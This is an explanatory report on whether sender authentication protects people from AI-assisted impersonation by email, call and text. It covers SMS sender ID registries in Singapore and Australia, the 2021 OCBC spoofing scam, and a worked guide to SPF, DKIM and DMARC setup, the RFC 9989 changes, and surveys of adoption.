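# Treating unauthenticated email, calls and texts as untrusted: does it protect against AI impersonation?

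## What changes when unverified messages are distrusted by default

For most of their history, email, telephone and text networks delivered messages without checking the sender's claimed identity. Engineers, phone companies and regulators have since built forms of sender authentication, which are technical or administrative checks that a sender is allowed to use the address, number or name shown. Default distrust is a rule for acting on the results of these checks. A message without a valid result gets a label, goes to a separate place or is blocked, whereas previously it would have been delivered normally.

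The rule targets impersonation, which is using any method to pose as a particular person or organisation and deceive someone. Spoofing is the narrower act of showing a sender address, phone number or sender name without the right to use it. Someone who rings from their own mobile and says "I'm calling from your bank" is impersonating the bank without spoofing. Sender authentication acts on spoofing and affects other impersonation only indirectly.

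### One text message on two networks

In December 2021, customers of OCBC, a large Singapore bank, received texts that showed "OCBC" as the sender and described a problem with their account or card. A link led to a copy of the bank's website that collected usernames, PINs and one-time passwords. OCBC Bank (2021) explained in a public warning that phones group texts by Sender ID, the name shown in place of a number, so the fakes appeared in the same thread as the bank's real messages. OCBC Bank (2022) reported a final count of 790 victims and S$13.7 million in losses, about 80% of it in the eight days from 23 December.

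The scammers impersonated the bank without breaking into it. Josephine Teo (2022), the minister responsible for communications, told Parliament in *Combating Online Phishing and Spoofing Scams* that the SMS protocol does not protect sender names, so a stranger could text under the bank's name and appear in its message thread. She compared them to people standing outside a branch in the right uniform and name tag. The scammers then logged in with customers' passwords, and the bank's checks accepted them as the customers.

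Under Singapore's new rules, the same text would be blocked. Once the bank has registered "OCBC", phone companies and SMS service providers compare the sender's details with the registry and drop the message because they do not match. The scammer might instead pick a name that resembles the bank's. Teo acknowledged that such a text would still get through a registry that protected only the names on it, and the government later closed the gap. Since 31 January 2023, any text with an unregistered name has arrived under the heading "Likely-SCAM", which IMDA, the country's telecoms and media regulator, likens to a spam bin in its *Factsheet on Full SMS Sender ID Registry Regime*. The customer still gets the text, but outside the bank's thread. IMDA expected the arrangement to last about six months, but it continues "until further notice", according to *SMS rules for Singapore*, a guide by the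 messaging vendor SureSMS updated in April 2026.

Many messages still arrive as before, because the registry covers sender names and certain short codes but not texts from ordinary mobile numbers or internet messaging. In September 2026, the Singapore Police Force warned in *Police Advisory On Phishing Scams Impersonating Dbs And Shopee Via Imessage* (2026) that scammers posing as fraud investigators from DBS, another bank, were sending alerts over Apple's iMessage. This looks like displacement, where fraud moves from a protected channel to a less protected one, though a single advisory cannot show that these scammers would otherwise have used SMS.

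### Why senders could name themselves

None of the three networks was carelessly designed. Jonathan Postel wrote the definition of SMTP, the protocol that moves email between servers, in 1982. According to Free Software Magazine's *The history and future of SMTP*, the internet then consisted mostly of military sites, universities and corporate laboratories, few enough that the participants could recognise one another. Connections were slow and unreliable, so the protocol put delivery first. American River College's *Spoofing/Authentication* explains that SMTP alone still gives recipients little means of confirming who wrote a message.

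*Secure Telephone Identity Problem Statement and Requirements* (Peterson, Schulzrinne and Tschofenig, 2014) describes a small set of telephone carriers that trusted each other to report the caller's number accurately, with no cryptographic check. This trust worked while the carriers were few, easy to identify and within reach of the law. Internet calling ended all three conditions, because a company in another country could act as a carrier, a customer or something in between. Text messaging has the same weakness, and business texts added another because senders fill in their own names.

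Networks also had good reasons not to require callers to show the number of the line they were using. Peterson and colleagues give the example of doctors who ring patients from a personal mobile and want the surgery's number to appear, and of call centres that ring on behalf of a client. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) adds shelters for victims of domestic violence, which need to hide their numbers, and calls such uses legitimate spoofing. Under the narrower definition above, the doctors are not spoofing, because they have the right to use the surgery's number. A checking system therefore needs evidence that the caller has permission to use the number, which the physical origin of a call does not provide.

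### Three questions that people run together

A recipient who sees a tick or a familiar name tends to take it as the answer to three separate questions:

1. May this sender use this identifier?
2. Who is the sender?
3. Is the request honest?

DMARC is an email standard that lets the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) say how receivers should treat mail that uses the domain and fails authentication. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, state that a pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised its use for that message, not that the message is safe or desirable to deliver. The standard does not deal with domains that look like someone else's, so a fraudster who owns a lookalike domain can send mail that passes. It also does not deal with the free-text name that many mail programs show beside the address.

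Whether a check also answers the second question depends on how the identifier was assigned. Peterson and colleagues warned that if numbers are cheap and the organisations assigning them do not establish who the customer is, callers will keep switching between valid identities. Text registries require more. IMDA's *Anti Scam Measures* requires a Singapore business number from every registrant, and the registry may ask about a trademark or other claim to the name. In Australia, the communications regulator ACMA (2025) tells phone companies to verify that a customer has a clear and legitimate reason to use a name, such as a match with its business name. A registered sender name is therefore better evidence of who is writing than an authenticated email domain, though its reliability still depends on how well the registrant was vetted.

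No check of this kind answers the third question. A properly registered company can lie to its customers. Mail from a thief who has taken over a real mailbox also passes, because the thief is using genuine credentials, as the thieves in the OCBC case did when they logged in to customers' accounts.

Distrusting unverified messages also produces false positives. Herr and Levine point out that some authorised mail fails DMARC, so any system that labels, sets aside or blocks messages that fail will treat some legitimate ones as untrusted.

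### Failed checks and missing checks

A message can be unverified because it failed a check or because it carried nothing to check. In Singapore, a stranger's text headed "OCBC" fails because the registry has an entry for that name and the sender does not match it, which is fairly strong evidence of spoofing. A text from a small clinic that never registered its name has no entry to match, and that is weak evidence either way.

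Herr and Levine place the handling of mail from domains with no DMARC record outside DMARC's scope, so each receiver decides how to treat it. American phone companies sign calls under a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN, which let the receiving company check the caller's number. A missing signature is often nobody's fault, because older non-IP networks cannot carry it and a legitimate call that crosses one arrives unsigned. American texts have no equivalent signature because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) judged text authentication too preliminary to require, the Congressional Research Service reports.

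The two cases also require work from different senders. A bank can make messages that copy its exact name fail the checks by enrolling only itself. If missing checks also count against a message, every honest sender has to enrol or be treated as suspect, including clinics and sports clubs that no scammer would bother to imitate. In return, messages from lookalike names, which don't fail any check, are no longer delivered normally either.

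A lack of verification is stronger evidence of fraud when more honest senders have enrolled. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 texts with sender names, 10 are fraudulent, none of those 10 uses a registered name, and all texts from unregistered names carry a label. If 90% of the 990 honest texts come from registered senders, the other 99 are labelled along with the 10 frauds, and about one labelled text in eleven is a scam. If registration rises to 99%, only about 10 honest texts are labelled along with the same 10 frauds, so about half of the labelled texts are scams.

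Australia's register took effect on 1 July 2026, and phone companies there must mark unregistered names "Unverified". ACMA's *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* (2026) says that such a text may come from a scammer or from a legitimate business that has not yet registered. Singapore's "Likely-SCAM" label is also based on the absence of a registration, but it is a much stronger claim. With the invented figures, "Likely-SCAM" would be wrong about ten times in eleven at 90% registration and about half the time at 99%. "Unverified" would be accurate in both cases, though perhaps easier to ignore.

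### Deliver, label, quarantine or block

Once a check has failed or proved impossible, somebody has to decide what becomes of the message.

| Response | What the recipient gets | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | The message, as normal | Mail that fails DMARC when the domain's owner has stated no preference | The receiving mail provider |
| Label | The message with a warning | "Unverified" texts in Australia | The regulator sets the rule, phone companies apply it, and the recipient decides what to believe |
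| Quarantine | The message in a separate place | Mail that fails DMARC when the owner has asked for quarantine | The domain's owner asks; the receiving provider chooses |
| Block | Nothing | Texts that copy a registered name in Singapore | The regulator sets the rule and the networks apply it |

The categories overlap in practice. Singapore's "Likely-SCAM" heading labels suspect texts and also gathers them in one thread, much as a quarantine folder would. Australia groups its "Unverified" texts in the same way.

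Email and telephony differ more than the table shows in who decides what happens to an unverified message. In email, the organisation whose name is at stake can only make a request. The receiving provider weighs that request with its other evidence and may do something else, as Herr and Levine make clear. Australian phone companies must follow the register's rules, and ACMA can seek court-ordered penalties of up to A$250,000 for each breach. American telephony combines the two approaches. The Congressional Research Service describes mandatory blocking of calls from listed numbers that should never make outgoing calls, and optional analytics that carriers can use to label suspicious calls as "spam".

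A label leaves the recipient to decide whether to trust a message. The recipient may have information that the network lacks, such as having a clinic appointment tomorrow, but is also the person the scammer is trying to rush. Advice attached to labels therefore tends to direct people to another channel. ACMA's *Some text messages to look different from 1 July* (2026) tells anyone in doubt to find verified contact details online or on a bill and use only those. This is a form of call-back, which means ending the contact and reaching the claimed sender through a number or app obtained independently. Blocking removes the need for the recipient to decide, but people who miss a blocked appointment reminder don't know to look for it.

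### What AI changes

The OCBC texts were short and generic, and the bank's name at the top did most of the persuading. AI makes other parts of an impersonation cheap:

- **Tailoring.** A message written for one person, with details of their job or family, used to cost a scammer time. A language model can write one for very little.
- **Language.** Clumsy grammar was a common warning sign, and a barrier for gangs working in a foreign language. Models write fluently in most widely used languages.
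- **Voice.** Software can imitate a particular person's voice from a recording, so recognising a relative or a manager by ear is weaker evidence than it was.
- **Live conversation.** Teo observed in 2022 that fake websites let scammers work faster and at greater scale because victims typed in their own details, with no human on the other end. Automated agents that can talk or text extend that advantage to conversations, many of them at once.

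Sender authentication checks the identifier and ignores the words and the voice, so better writing does not help a text with the forged sender name "OCBC" get past the registry. A cloned voice calling from a spoofed number is subject to the same check as any other spoofed call, but the same voice calling from a number the scammer legitimately holds will pass.

The indirect effects are harder to judge. Where each new number, domain or sender name costs money and requires proof of identity, a scammer who can write a million messages still needs one of these to send them from, and loses it when someone reports it. This limits the volume of scams, and AI alone does not remove that limit. It is less of an obstacle to a scammer who spends a long time talking to one wealthy target, since a single valid number is enough. Meanwhile, as grammar and familiar voices become less reliable clues, recipients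 have more reason to rely on the identifier, so more harm results when they mistake a passed authentication check for proof that the sender is honest.

### Four questions to ask of any regime

Someone who has to run or judge one of these systems can begin with the same four questions, whatever the channel.

1. **How many senders does it cover?** ACMA counted more than 17,000 registered sender names in June 2026. The figure means little without the number still in use and unregistered, or the share of fraud that arrives by channels outside the register.
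2. **What does the check prove?** It may establish permission to use an identifier, or the legal identity of the user as well. The answer depends mostly on the vetting done before any message goes out.
3. **What happens on failure?** A system that checks every message and then delivers them all has changed nothing for the recipient. The answer should also cover messages that carry nothing to check.
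4. **Who bears the errors?** Scams that get through and honest messages that do not are both errors, and they land on different people. OCBC reimbursed its 790 customers in full, but called this a one-off gesture of goodwill. An Australian business that has not registered its name risks having customers ignore its texts or take them for scams, and the customer who misses a delivery or an appointment shares that cost.

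## Setting up email authentication

A domain owner sets up email authentication mostly by publishing text records in the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory that computers use to look up internet names. The SPF (Sender Policy Framework) record lists the servers allowed to send the domain's mail. The DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) record holds a key for checking signatures on messages. The DMARC record connects both checks to the sender address that the reader sees.

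That connection is needed because one email can carry three different domains, which *Split Alignment* (Hamza, Jonker and colleagues, 2026) calls the envelope, signer and visible domains. SPF checks the envelope domain, to which servers return undeliverable mail. DKIM checks the signer domain, which appears in the DKIM signature. The visible domain is the one in the From line. A scammer can therefore pass both checks with their own domain and still put a bank's address in the From line. To pass DMARC, a message must pass at least one of the two checks for a domain that matches, or "aligns with", the visible one.

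### Publishing the records

Suppose a clinic owns the invented domain harbourclinic.example and sends its mail from one server, at the address 192.0.2.10. Herr and Levine put the steps in this order: SPF, DKIM, a mailbox for reports, and only then the DMARC record. When the clinic has finished, its DNS holds three records (with the key shortened here):

```
harbourclinic.example                 TXT  "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 ~all"
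k1._domainkey.harbourclinic.example   TXT  "v=DKIM1; p=MIIBIjANBg..."
_dmarc.harbourclinic.example          TXT  "v=DMARC1; p=none;

rua=mailto:dmarc@harbourclinic.example"
```

A receiving server reads the SPF record from left to right and stops at the first term that matches the server delivering the message. Here "ip4:192.0.2.10" matches the clinic's own server, which gives a pass. The term "all" matches every other server. Written as "-all", it gives a fail, as "~all" a softer fail, and as "?all" a neutral result. With no character in front, it gives a pass to every server on the internet. An owner who sends mail through another company can add an "include" term, which brings in that company's list of servers.

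Specialists disagree about "~all". *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026), a survey of 129 organisations, classes it as a permissive setting and found it at 27% of them. But Herr and Levine warn that some receivers check SPF before the message arrives and reject any hard fail. They can therefore reject a message with a valid DKIM signature before DMARC is checked, and that message will never appear in the domain owner's reports. The clinic uses "~all" to avoid this. Doing so weakens protection little at the DMARC stage, where only an SPF pass counts, so a soft fail doesn't help a spoofer.

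For DKIM, the clinic creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key on its mail server and publishes the public key in DNS. The server signs each outgoing message with the private key and adds a header containing the signing domain ("d=harbourclinic.example") and a selector ("s=k1"), which identifies the DNS record the receiver needs to fetch. The signature covers the body and some of the headers, including the From line, so a valid signature shows that nobody has altered those parts in transit.

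Herr and Levine recommend using both SPF and DKIM because the two methods fail in different circumstances. For example, if a patient's old university address forwards mail to a current mailbox, the clinic's email arrives from the university's server, which is not on the clinic's SPF list. The SPF check will usually fail, but the DKIM signature generally remains valid.

### Following three messages to pass or fail

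Three messages reach the same mail provider. All of them show reception@harbourclinic.example in the From line.

| Message | Sending server | Envelope domain | Signer domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment letter from the clinic | 192.0.2.10 | harbourclinic.example | harbourclinic.example |
| Fake invoice from a scammer | 203.0.113.50 | quickhost.example | none |
| Newsletter from a mailing service | 198.51.100.7 | postrunner.example | postrunner.example |

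For the appointment letter, the provider looks up the SPF record of harbourclinic.example and finds the sending server listed there. It then fetches the clinic's public key and uses it to verify the signature. Both checks pass for the domain in the From line, so the letter passes DMARC, although either check would have been enough.

The fake invoice also passes SPF, because the scammer owns quickhost.example and has listed the server in that domain's record, as any domain owner can. It fails DMARC because quickhost.example does not match the visible domain and the message has no signature. If the scammer had put harbourclinic.example in the envelope as well, the domains would have matched, but SPF would not have passed because the server is not on the clinic's list.

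The clinic pays a mailing service to send its newsletter, and this legitimate mail fails DMARC too. SPF and DKIM both pass for the service's domain, postrunner.example, but nothing in DNS connects that domain with the clinic. Herr and Levine note that domain owners have no generally accepted way to publish a list of outside domains that may sign or send on their behalf. The service therefore has to sign as the clinic. It supplies a public key, which the clinic publishes under a new selector at pr1.\_domainkey.harbourclinic.example. The next newsletter carries a signature with "d=harbourclinic.example". SPF still passes only for the service's domain, but DKIM now passes for the clinic's, so the newsletter passes DMARC.

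The checks verify the domain but not the name before the @, such as "reception", so once the mailing service has a working key, it can also send mail from director@harbourclinic.example that passes the checks.

### Relaxed and strict alignment

In the example, the aligned domains are identical, which satisfies strict alignment. By default, DMARC uses relaxed alignment, in which two names align if they share an organisational domain, usually the name that the organisation registered. An SPF pass for bounce.harbourclinic.example would count for harbourclinic.example under relaxed alignment but not under strict alignment. Domain owners choose between the two separately for SPF and DKIM, using the "aspf" and "adkim" tags in the DMARC record.

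Relaxed alignment suits mailing services, many of which use a subdomain of the customer's domain in the envelope so that their own servers can collect undeliverable mail. Strict SPF alignment would treat that subdomain as a mismatch. Hamza and colleagues read the documentation of 11 email services. Four recommended relaxed alignment, six made no recommendation, and Google said relaxed alignment was sufficient in most cases. About 90% of the 3.2 million organisational domains in their data used relaxed alignment, mostly by default.

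However, a weak SPF record on any subdomain can expose the main domain. The clinic might have run a booking system from a rented cloud server and left the SPF record in place after shutting the system down. Anyone who later rented the same server address could then send email that passes as the clinic's. Hamza and colleagues examined 34.6 million subdomains and found 528,000 with SPF records that either authorised every server on the internet or listed addresses available from cloud companies. These belonged to about 81,000 organisations, and in 97% of cases the weakness extended to the organisation's other domains. The figures measure exposure and don't show that anyone exploited it.

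The same search turned up only 11 compromised DKIM keys. The comparison probably makes DKIM look safer than it is, since the researchers could test for keys with known flaws or from a known leak but not for keys stolen in secret. Still, the gap is very large, and it led them to propose a configuration in which DMARC depends on DKIM alone. The owner sets both alignment rules to strict, publishes an SPF record for the main domain that authorises no servers, and moves the working SPF record to a subdomain used only in the envelope. To pass DMARC, every message must then carry a signature from the exact domain in the From line.

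The researchers tried this with 15 mail services, and genuine messages arrived just as they did with an ordinary set-up. Four of the services handled strict alignment wrongly. Three have since fixed the fault, and the fourth called its behaviour deliberate. The drawback is losing a fallback when a signature breaks in transit. The proposal also departs from Herr and Levine, who require aligned results from both SPF and DKIM for "full participation". The group that revised DMARC discussed dropping SPF altogether but did not reach consensus.

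### Policies and reports

The owner's policy concerns only what should happen to mail that fails DMARC and doesn't affect whether a message passes. With "p=none", the monitoring policy, the owner expresses no preference, and receivers must not change their handling because of it. Under this policy, the fake invoice would fail DMARC but could still reach the inbox. With "p=quarantine", the owner tells receivers that failing mail is suspicious, and with "p=reject", that a failure clearly shows an invalid use of the domain. These last two are enforcement policies, but the receiver makes the final decision under either.

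The policy also covers subdomains unless the owner sets a different one for them with the "sp" tag. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) warns against a weaker subdomain policy, because a scammer could then invent a plausible subdomain to avoid the stricter policy on the main domain.

Domain owners usually begin with a monitoring policy because few of them know everyone who sends mail in their name. They find out from aggregate reports, which list the servers that have sent mail using the domain and show whether it passed the checks. Participating receivers should send these reports to the address in the "rua" tag at least once a day, though they aren't required to. The reports are formatted for software, so most owners need a tool or an outside service to read them.

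The clinic's first reports would show its own server passing and two unfamiliar servers, 198.51.100.7 and 203.0.113.50, failing. The reports would not show which server sent the newsletter and which sent the scam. Somebody has to recognise the mailing service, which in a large organisation means finding the department that hired it. Herr and Levine require owners to fix their legitimate mail before moving to enforcement, and say that this may take many months, depending on how often the owner sends. A charity that mails its donors once a year could easily miss that mailing if it monitored for only a few weeks.

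Owners can also request failure reports on individual messages through the "ruf" tag, but most receivers don't send them for privacy reasons. When either kind of report goes to an analysis company at another domain, that company has to publish a DNS record accepting the reports, so that nobody can flood a stranger with them.

### What RFC 9989 changed

The current DMARC specification is RFC 9989, published in May 2026 in the series that holds the internet's technical standards. It replaces RFC 7489, from March 2015. An informal industry consortium including Google, Microsoft and PayPal produced the original version, which was published as an informational document outside the normal process of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The new version is on the IETF's standards track and represents the consensus of the IETF community. Herr and Levine's last draft, submitted in April 2025,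 listed "Proposed Standard" as its intended status.

The basic test has not changed. The biggest change is in how a receiver finds the organisational domain, on which relaxed alignment depends. For the clinic, this is the last two parts of the domain name, but under .co.uk, where unrelated companies register names, it is the last three. Receivers used to consult a public suffix list, a file of such shared endings. RFC 7489 did not require a particular list or specify how often to update it, so two receivers could reach different answers about the same message.

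Receivers now work out the answer from DNS with a procedure called the tree walk. If a message comes from appointments.north.harbourclinic.example and that name has no DMARC record, the receiver removes one part at a time from the left and looks again:

```
_dmarc.appointments.north.harbourclinic.example
_dmarc.north.harbourclinic.example
_dmarc.harbourclinic.example
_dmarc.example
```

If the walk finds records at more than one level, the shortest name with a record is normally the organisational domain, and that record supplies the policy. A department that runs its own mail might be surprised that its record at north.harbourclinic.example governs only mail from exactly that name, while mail from appointments.north.harbourclinic.example follows the main clinic's policy. The department can change this by adding "psd=n" to its record, which declares its name to be a separate organisational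 domain and stops the walk there. Mail from the department then stops aligning with the clinic's other names, so an SPF or DKIM pass for the main domain no longer helps it pass DMARC.

Receivers make at most eight queries per walk, which prevents an attacker from overloading them with very long names. During the changeover, a receiver with older software may still reach a different result. Herr and Levine say that owners can avoid this problem by using strict alignment and publishing a record for every domain that appears in their From lines.

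The revision also added three tags and removed three:

| Tag | Change | Function |
|---|---|---|
| np | Added | Sets a policy for subdomains that do not exist |
| psd | Added | Marks the boundary between a shared ending and an organisation's names |
| t | Added | Turns on test mode |
| pct | Removed | Applied the policy to a percentage of failing mail |
| rf | Removed | Set the format of failure reports |
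| ri | Removed | Set the interval between aggregate reports |

Cautious domain owners can start with the "np" tag, which covers subdomains that don't exist, because legitimate mail rarely comes from them. The clinic could ask receivers to reject unauthenticated mail from subdomains it never created, such as billing.harbourclinic.example, while it is still monitoring the names it uses.

Removing "pct" may cause more trouble. Owners used it to introduce a strict policy gradually, but Herr and Levine report that receivers seldom applied it accurately at any value except 0 and 100. Owners also came to use the 0 setting to tell mailing lists and other intermediaries to rewrite the From line, and "t=y" preserves that use. "t=y" turns on test mode, in which receivers treat "reject" as "quarantine" and "quarantine" as "none". An owner who still publishes "p=reject; pct=10" can expect receivers that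 follow the new standard to ignore the percentage and apply the reject policy to all failing mail.

The policy tag no longer has to come straight after the version tag, and a record with no policy now counts as "p=none" if it contains a valid reporting address. In a scan of 100,000 popular domains in April 2025, Länge and colleagues found 625 records that were invalid under the old rules, 72 of them because of the order of these two tags.

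### How set-up goes wrong

*Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on SPF errors. Despite the citation date, the paper first appeared at a 2023 conference, and its data run from January to May of that year. The researchers checked 12.8 million domains from a ranking of popular websites. Of these, 56.5% had an SPF record, and 2.9% of the records, about 211,000, contained errors that could stop them working.

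The most common error, at 43% of the total, was a reference to another domain's SPF record that the checking software could not find. Another 18% were typing mistakes, such as writing "ipv4" for "ip4", leaving a space after a colon, or pasting two records together. A further 23% exceeded the limit of ten DNS lookups that a receiver may make while evaluating SPF. This error is hard to spot by reading the record, because every "include" uses at least one lookup, as do any further includes inside it. Owners often exceed the limit by following instructions. The researchers found 85,915 domains that included a record over the limit, and about 80% of them had taken it from one hosting company, Bluehost, whose recommended record needed 14 lookups alone.

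Other surveys report much higher error rates because they count more things as errors. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) found faulty email authentication at 766 of 915 Chilean operators of vital services (84%), but it counts a DMARC monitoring policy as a fault, even though that is the recommended starting point.

SPF records that authorise too many servers are far more common than broken ones. Czybik and colleagues found that 34.7% of domains with SPF allowed more than 100,000 addresses to send their mail, while about a third allowed fewer than 20. Nearly all the large totals came from includes. Microsoft's include covered 491,520 addresses and appeared in the records of 2.5 million domains.

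A domain that authorises many IP addresses in its SPF record may not be at risk if its provider stops customers from using each other's domains. To test this, the researchers rented web space from five hosting companies, for about €30 in total, and sent test messages to themselves. At four of the five, they could send mail that passed SPF as other customers' domains, 26,095 in all, including those of banks and political parties. Three of those four companies authorised fewer than 3,100 addresses each, so the number of addresses was a poor guide to the risk. The risk depended on whether strangers shared the servers and whether the company checked which domain each customer used. DKIM would not have stopped these messages, because one aligned SPF pass is enough to pass DMARC.

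A broken record makes legitimate mail fail SPF, which the owner can see in aggregate reports, although a valid DKIM signature may still get the mail delivered, so that fixing the record doesn't seem urgent. With an over-permissive record, spoofed messages appear in the reports as passes, so the owner will notice them only by looking for unfamiliar servers among the successful results. Herr and Levine therefore advise owners to review their SPF records before publishing a DMARC policy and regularly afterwards. An owner who cannot avoid listing a shared source can put a "?" in front of it. A match then gives a neutral result, which DMARC does not count as a pass, so mail from that source has to rely on DKIM to pass.

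Faults in the DMARC record can leave the owner without reports. Among the 625 invalid records that Länge and colleagues found, 202 had a badly written reporting address, often without the required "mailto:", and another 122 pointed to a domain that could not receive mail. Of the valid records, 21.8% gave no reporting address. If such a record also has a monitoring policy, the owner neither asks receivers to act nor gets any reports.

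Telling domain owners about errors in their SPF records has had little effect. Czybik and colleagues sent 111,951 emails that described the fault and how to fix it. They received about 300 grateful replies and three complaints, but two weeks later only 3.3% of all the errors had gone. That total includes missing-record errors, which the emails did not cover. Their counts imply that those errors fell by 2.9%, against 3.6% for the types that owners were told about. The emails may therefore have added less than one percentage point to the decline, although the groups are not strictly comparable because some faults are easier to fix than others.

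Typing mistakes fell by 5.7% and lookup-limit errors by only 1.6%, probably because domain owners often cannot fix a record that belongs to their provider. Providers can fix these records themselves, and Bluehost's recommended record reached 68,347 domains, roughly ten times the 6,931 errors that disappeared after the whole campaign.

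## Moving email from monitoring to rejection

Few domain owners acted when told about their mistakes. Large mailbox providers have more leverage because they can refuse a sender's mail. Since 2024 they have required bulk senders to publish DMARC records, but most domains with a record still use only the monitoring policy, which gives receivers no instructions for handling spoofed mail.

### What Google, Yahoo and Microsoft require

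Gmail began requiring all senders to use some form of authentication in 2022. In *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023), Google announced stricter rules for bulk senders, those sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. Yahoo backed the plan in the same announcement. Both companies' changes began in February 2024. Yahoo's also covered AOL addresses, according to City of Montreal's *Changes at Gmail and Yahoo starting from February 1st, 2024*.

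Google's *Email sender guidelines* require everyone who sends email to personal Gmail accounts to set up SPF or DKIM. Bulk senders need both, and the domain in the From line must align with at least one of them. They also need a DMARC record, but its policy "can be set to none".

Yahoo is less precise about who counts as a bulk sender. Yahoo's Marcel Becker thinks any organisation that regularly sends mass messages should consider itself one, according to Mailgun, a company that sends email for businesses. Microsoft followed with similar rules in May 2025, according to Deliverability Checker's *Google and Yahoo Bulk Sender Requirements*. A monitoring policy meets the minimum for Google, Yahoo and Microsoft, according to *DMARC Enforcement*, a guide from another vendor, DMARC Creator.

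Google tightened its enforcement in stages. It started with temporary errors, which delay a message and give the reason. In April 2024, it began gradually rejecting mail that broke the rules. It stepped up temporary and permanent rejections in November 2025, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. The requirements did not change, as Spam Resource noted in *Google warns* (2025).

A missing DMARC record draws one of Google's lighter penalties. Bulk mail that lacks SPF or DKIM, or fails alignment, may bounce or go to spam. A sender with no DMARC record loses access to Google's help with delivery problems, and Gmail can also slow down the sender's mail, according to Google's list of error codes.

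The rules may still give a domain at p=none some protection. Gmail can reject unaligned bulk mail whatever the domain owner's policy, so it might block a large spoofing campaign in the clinic's name. But Google also says it typically handles mail that fails DMARC according to the owner's policy, so the size of this benefit is hard to judge. And the rules cover only mail to personal Gmail accounts, so they don't apply to a single fake invoice sent to a company's accounts department, whether the company uses Google Workspace or its own server.

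### Why surveys disagree about adoption

Three surveys from 2026 appear to differ widely on DMARC adoption. EasyDMARC (2026), which sells DMARC tools, found records at 52.1% of 1.8 million leading domains, up from 47.7% a year earlier. DMARCguard, another vendor, found them at 30.4% of 5.5 million domains in *Email Authentication 2026* (2026). Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, found records at 458,467 of the top million domains on 18 July, and 46.9% of those 458,467 enforced their policy.

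Some of these percentages describe all domains and others only the domains that publish a record. The surveys' own counts allow a comparison on both bases, if Berezin's list held a full million domains:

| Survey | Domains in sample | Publish a record | Enforce, as share of all domains | Enforce, as share of publishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyDMARC, March 2026 | 1.8 million | 52.1% | 22.9% | 43.9% |
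| DMARCguard, February 2026 | 5.5 million | 30.4% | 12.8% | 42.0% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | 1 million | 45.8% | 21.5% | 46.9% |

The last column varies little. In each sample, somewhat under half of the domains with a DMARC record are set to have receivers act on mail that fails the check.

The share of domains that publish a DMARC record depends heavily on how far down the popularity ranking a survey goes. DMARCguard found records at 62.5% of the 10,000 most visited domains, about twice the rate in its full sample. But EasyDMARC's sample is larger than Berezin's and its rate is still higher, so popularity can't explain that difference. The two may have used different lists or treated inactive domains differently. Berezin also counted a domain as enforcing only if its policy applied to all failing mail, so a looser definition would have raised Berezin's enforcement figure.

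All three surveys count domains without weighting them by how much mail they send or how often scammers copy them. Enforcement is much more common among very large companies. EasyDMARC found that over 80% of the Fortune 500 enforce, while more than half of the Inc. 5000, a list of fast-growing American companies, were still monitoring. It attributes the delay partly to the number of outside services that send mail for a typical company.

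Many other owners don't seem to be preparing for enforcement. The most common record in Berezin's data, published by 58,064 domains, is just "v=DMARC1; p=none;". Another 32,682 domains publish the same text without the last semicolon. Together they make up about a fifth of all publishers. Neither version contains a reporting address, so their owners won't receive the reports that monitoring is meant to provide. Berezin attributes this to people copying a starter record to satisfy the 2024 rules and never returning to it.

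The enforcing share in Berezin's data fell by 0.44 percentage points in the 30 days before the July snapshot. Owners may not be abandoning enforcement, since new publishers at p=none or ordinary turnover in the list of popular domains would also lower the share, and one month is too short to establish a trend. Still, the fall suggests that domains are not moving towards enforcement on their own.

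### What Google's 65% measures

Google's main evidence that its rules worked is a set of figures that Kumaran gave Davey Winder of Forbes in October 2024. According to mundo1phone's *Google Confirms New Gmail Security Boost For 2.5 Billion Users* (2024), a repost of Winder's article, Gmail users were sent 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, and 265 billion fewer in 2024. The number of bulk senders following good security practice rose by 50%. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* also credits the figures to Google.

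Kumaran gave the 265 billion figure in early October, so it can't cover all of 2024. If it covers the same period as the 65%, Gmail users received about 143 billion unauthenticated messages instead of about 408 billion. Averaged over the year to that point, the reduction is a little under a billion messages a day. In 2023, Kumaran said Gmail blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day.

The figures are good evidence that senders changed their behaviour, but much weaker evidence about fraud, because they count unauthenticated messages, not fraudulent ones. If the clinic's newsletter first gained a valid signature in 2024, it left the count even though it had never been fraudulent. A scammer who registered a domain and set up SPF for it also left the count, and may have carried on as before.

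DMARC may also help indirectly, because a receiver can safely attach a domain's reputation to a message that passes, as Herr and Levine explain. Gmail's filters can then penalise a domain for its past behaviour with less risk of punishing an owner whose domain someone else has forged. Kumaran made a similar point in 2023. The number of unauthenticated messages that users received had fallen by 75% after the earlier rule, and Google had since blocked billions of malicious messages "with higher precision".

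A later announcement from Google comes closer to measuring fraud. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) reports that Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Wen credits new security features and describes two AI models that Google had added to its filters, but does not mention the sender rules. The rules may also have helped, but we can't tell how much from the fall in user reports because both changes came in the same year.

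### How forwarding and mailing lists break authentication

Some domain owners have a better reason to stop at monitoring, because legitimate mail can fail DMARC when it reaches the recipient indirectly. Ordinary forwarding is the milder problem. A forwarded message, like the clinic's letter to the patient's old university address, usually fails SPF but still passes DMARC on its DKIM signature if nobody has altered it.

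A domain without DKIM has no such fallback. DMARCguard found SPF but no DKIM key at 43% of the domains with a DMARC record. The true share is probably lower, because the scanner tried only six common selectors and would have missed a key published under any other.

Mailing lists cause more trouble because they usually alter messages. Suppose that the clinic publishes p=reject and one of its nurses writes to a discussion list for children's nurses:

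1. The message leaves the clinic with a valid DKIM signature and reaches the list's server.
2. The list software adds "[Nurses]" to the subject line and an unsubscribe link at the bottom.
3. The software sends a copy to each subscriber from its own server, with its own domain in the envelope so that it can collect undeliverable copies. The nurse's address stays in the From line.
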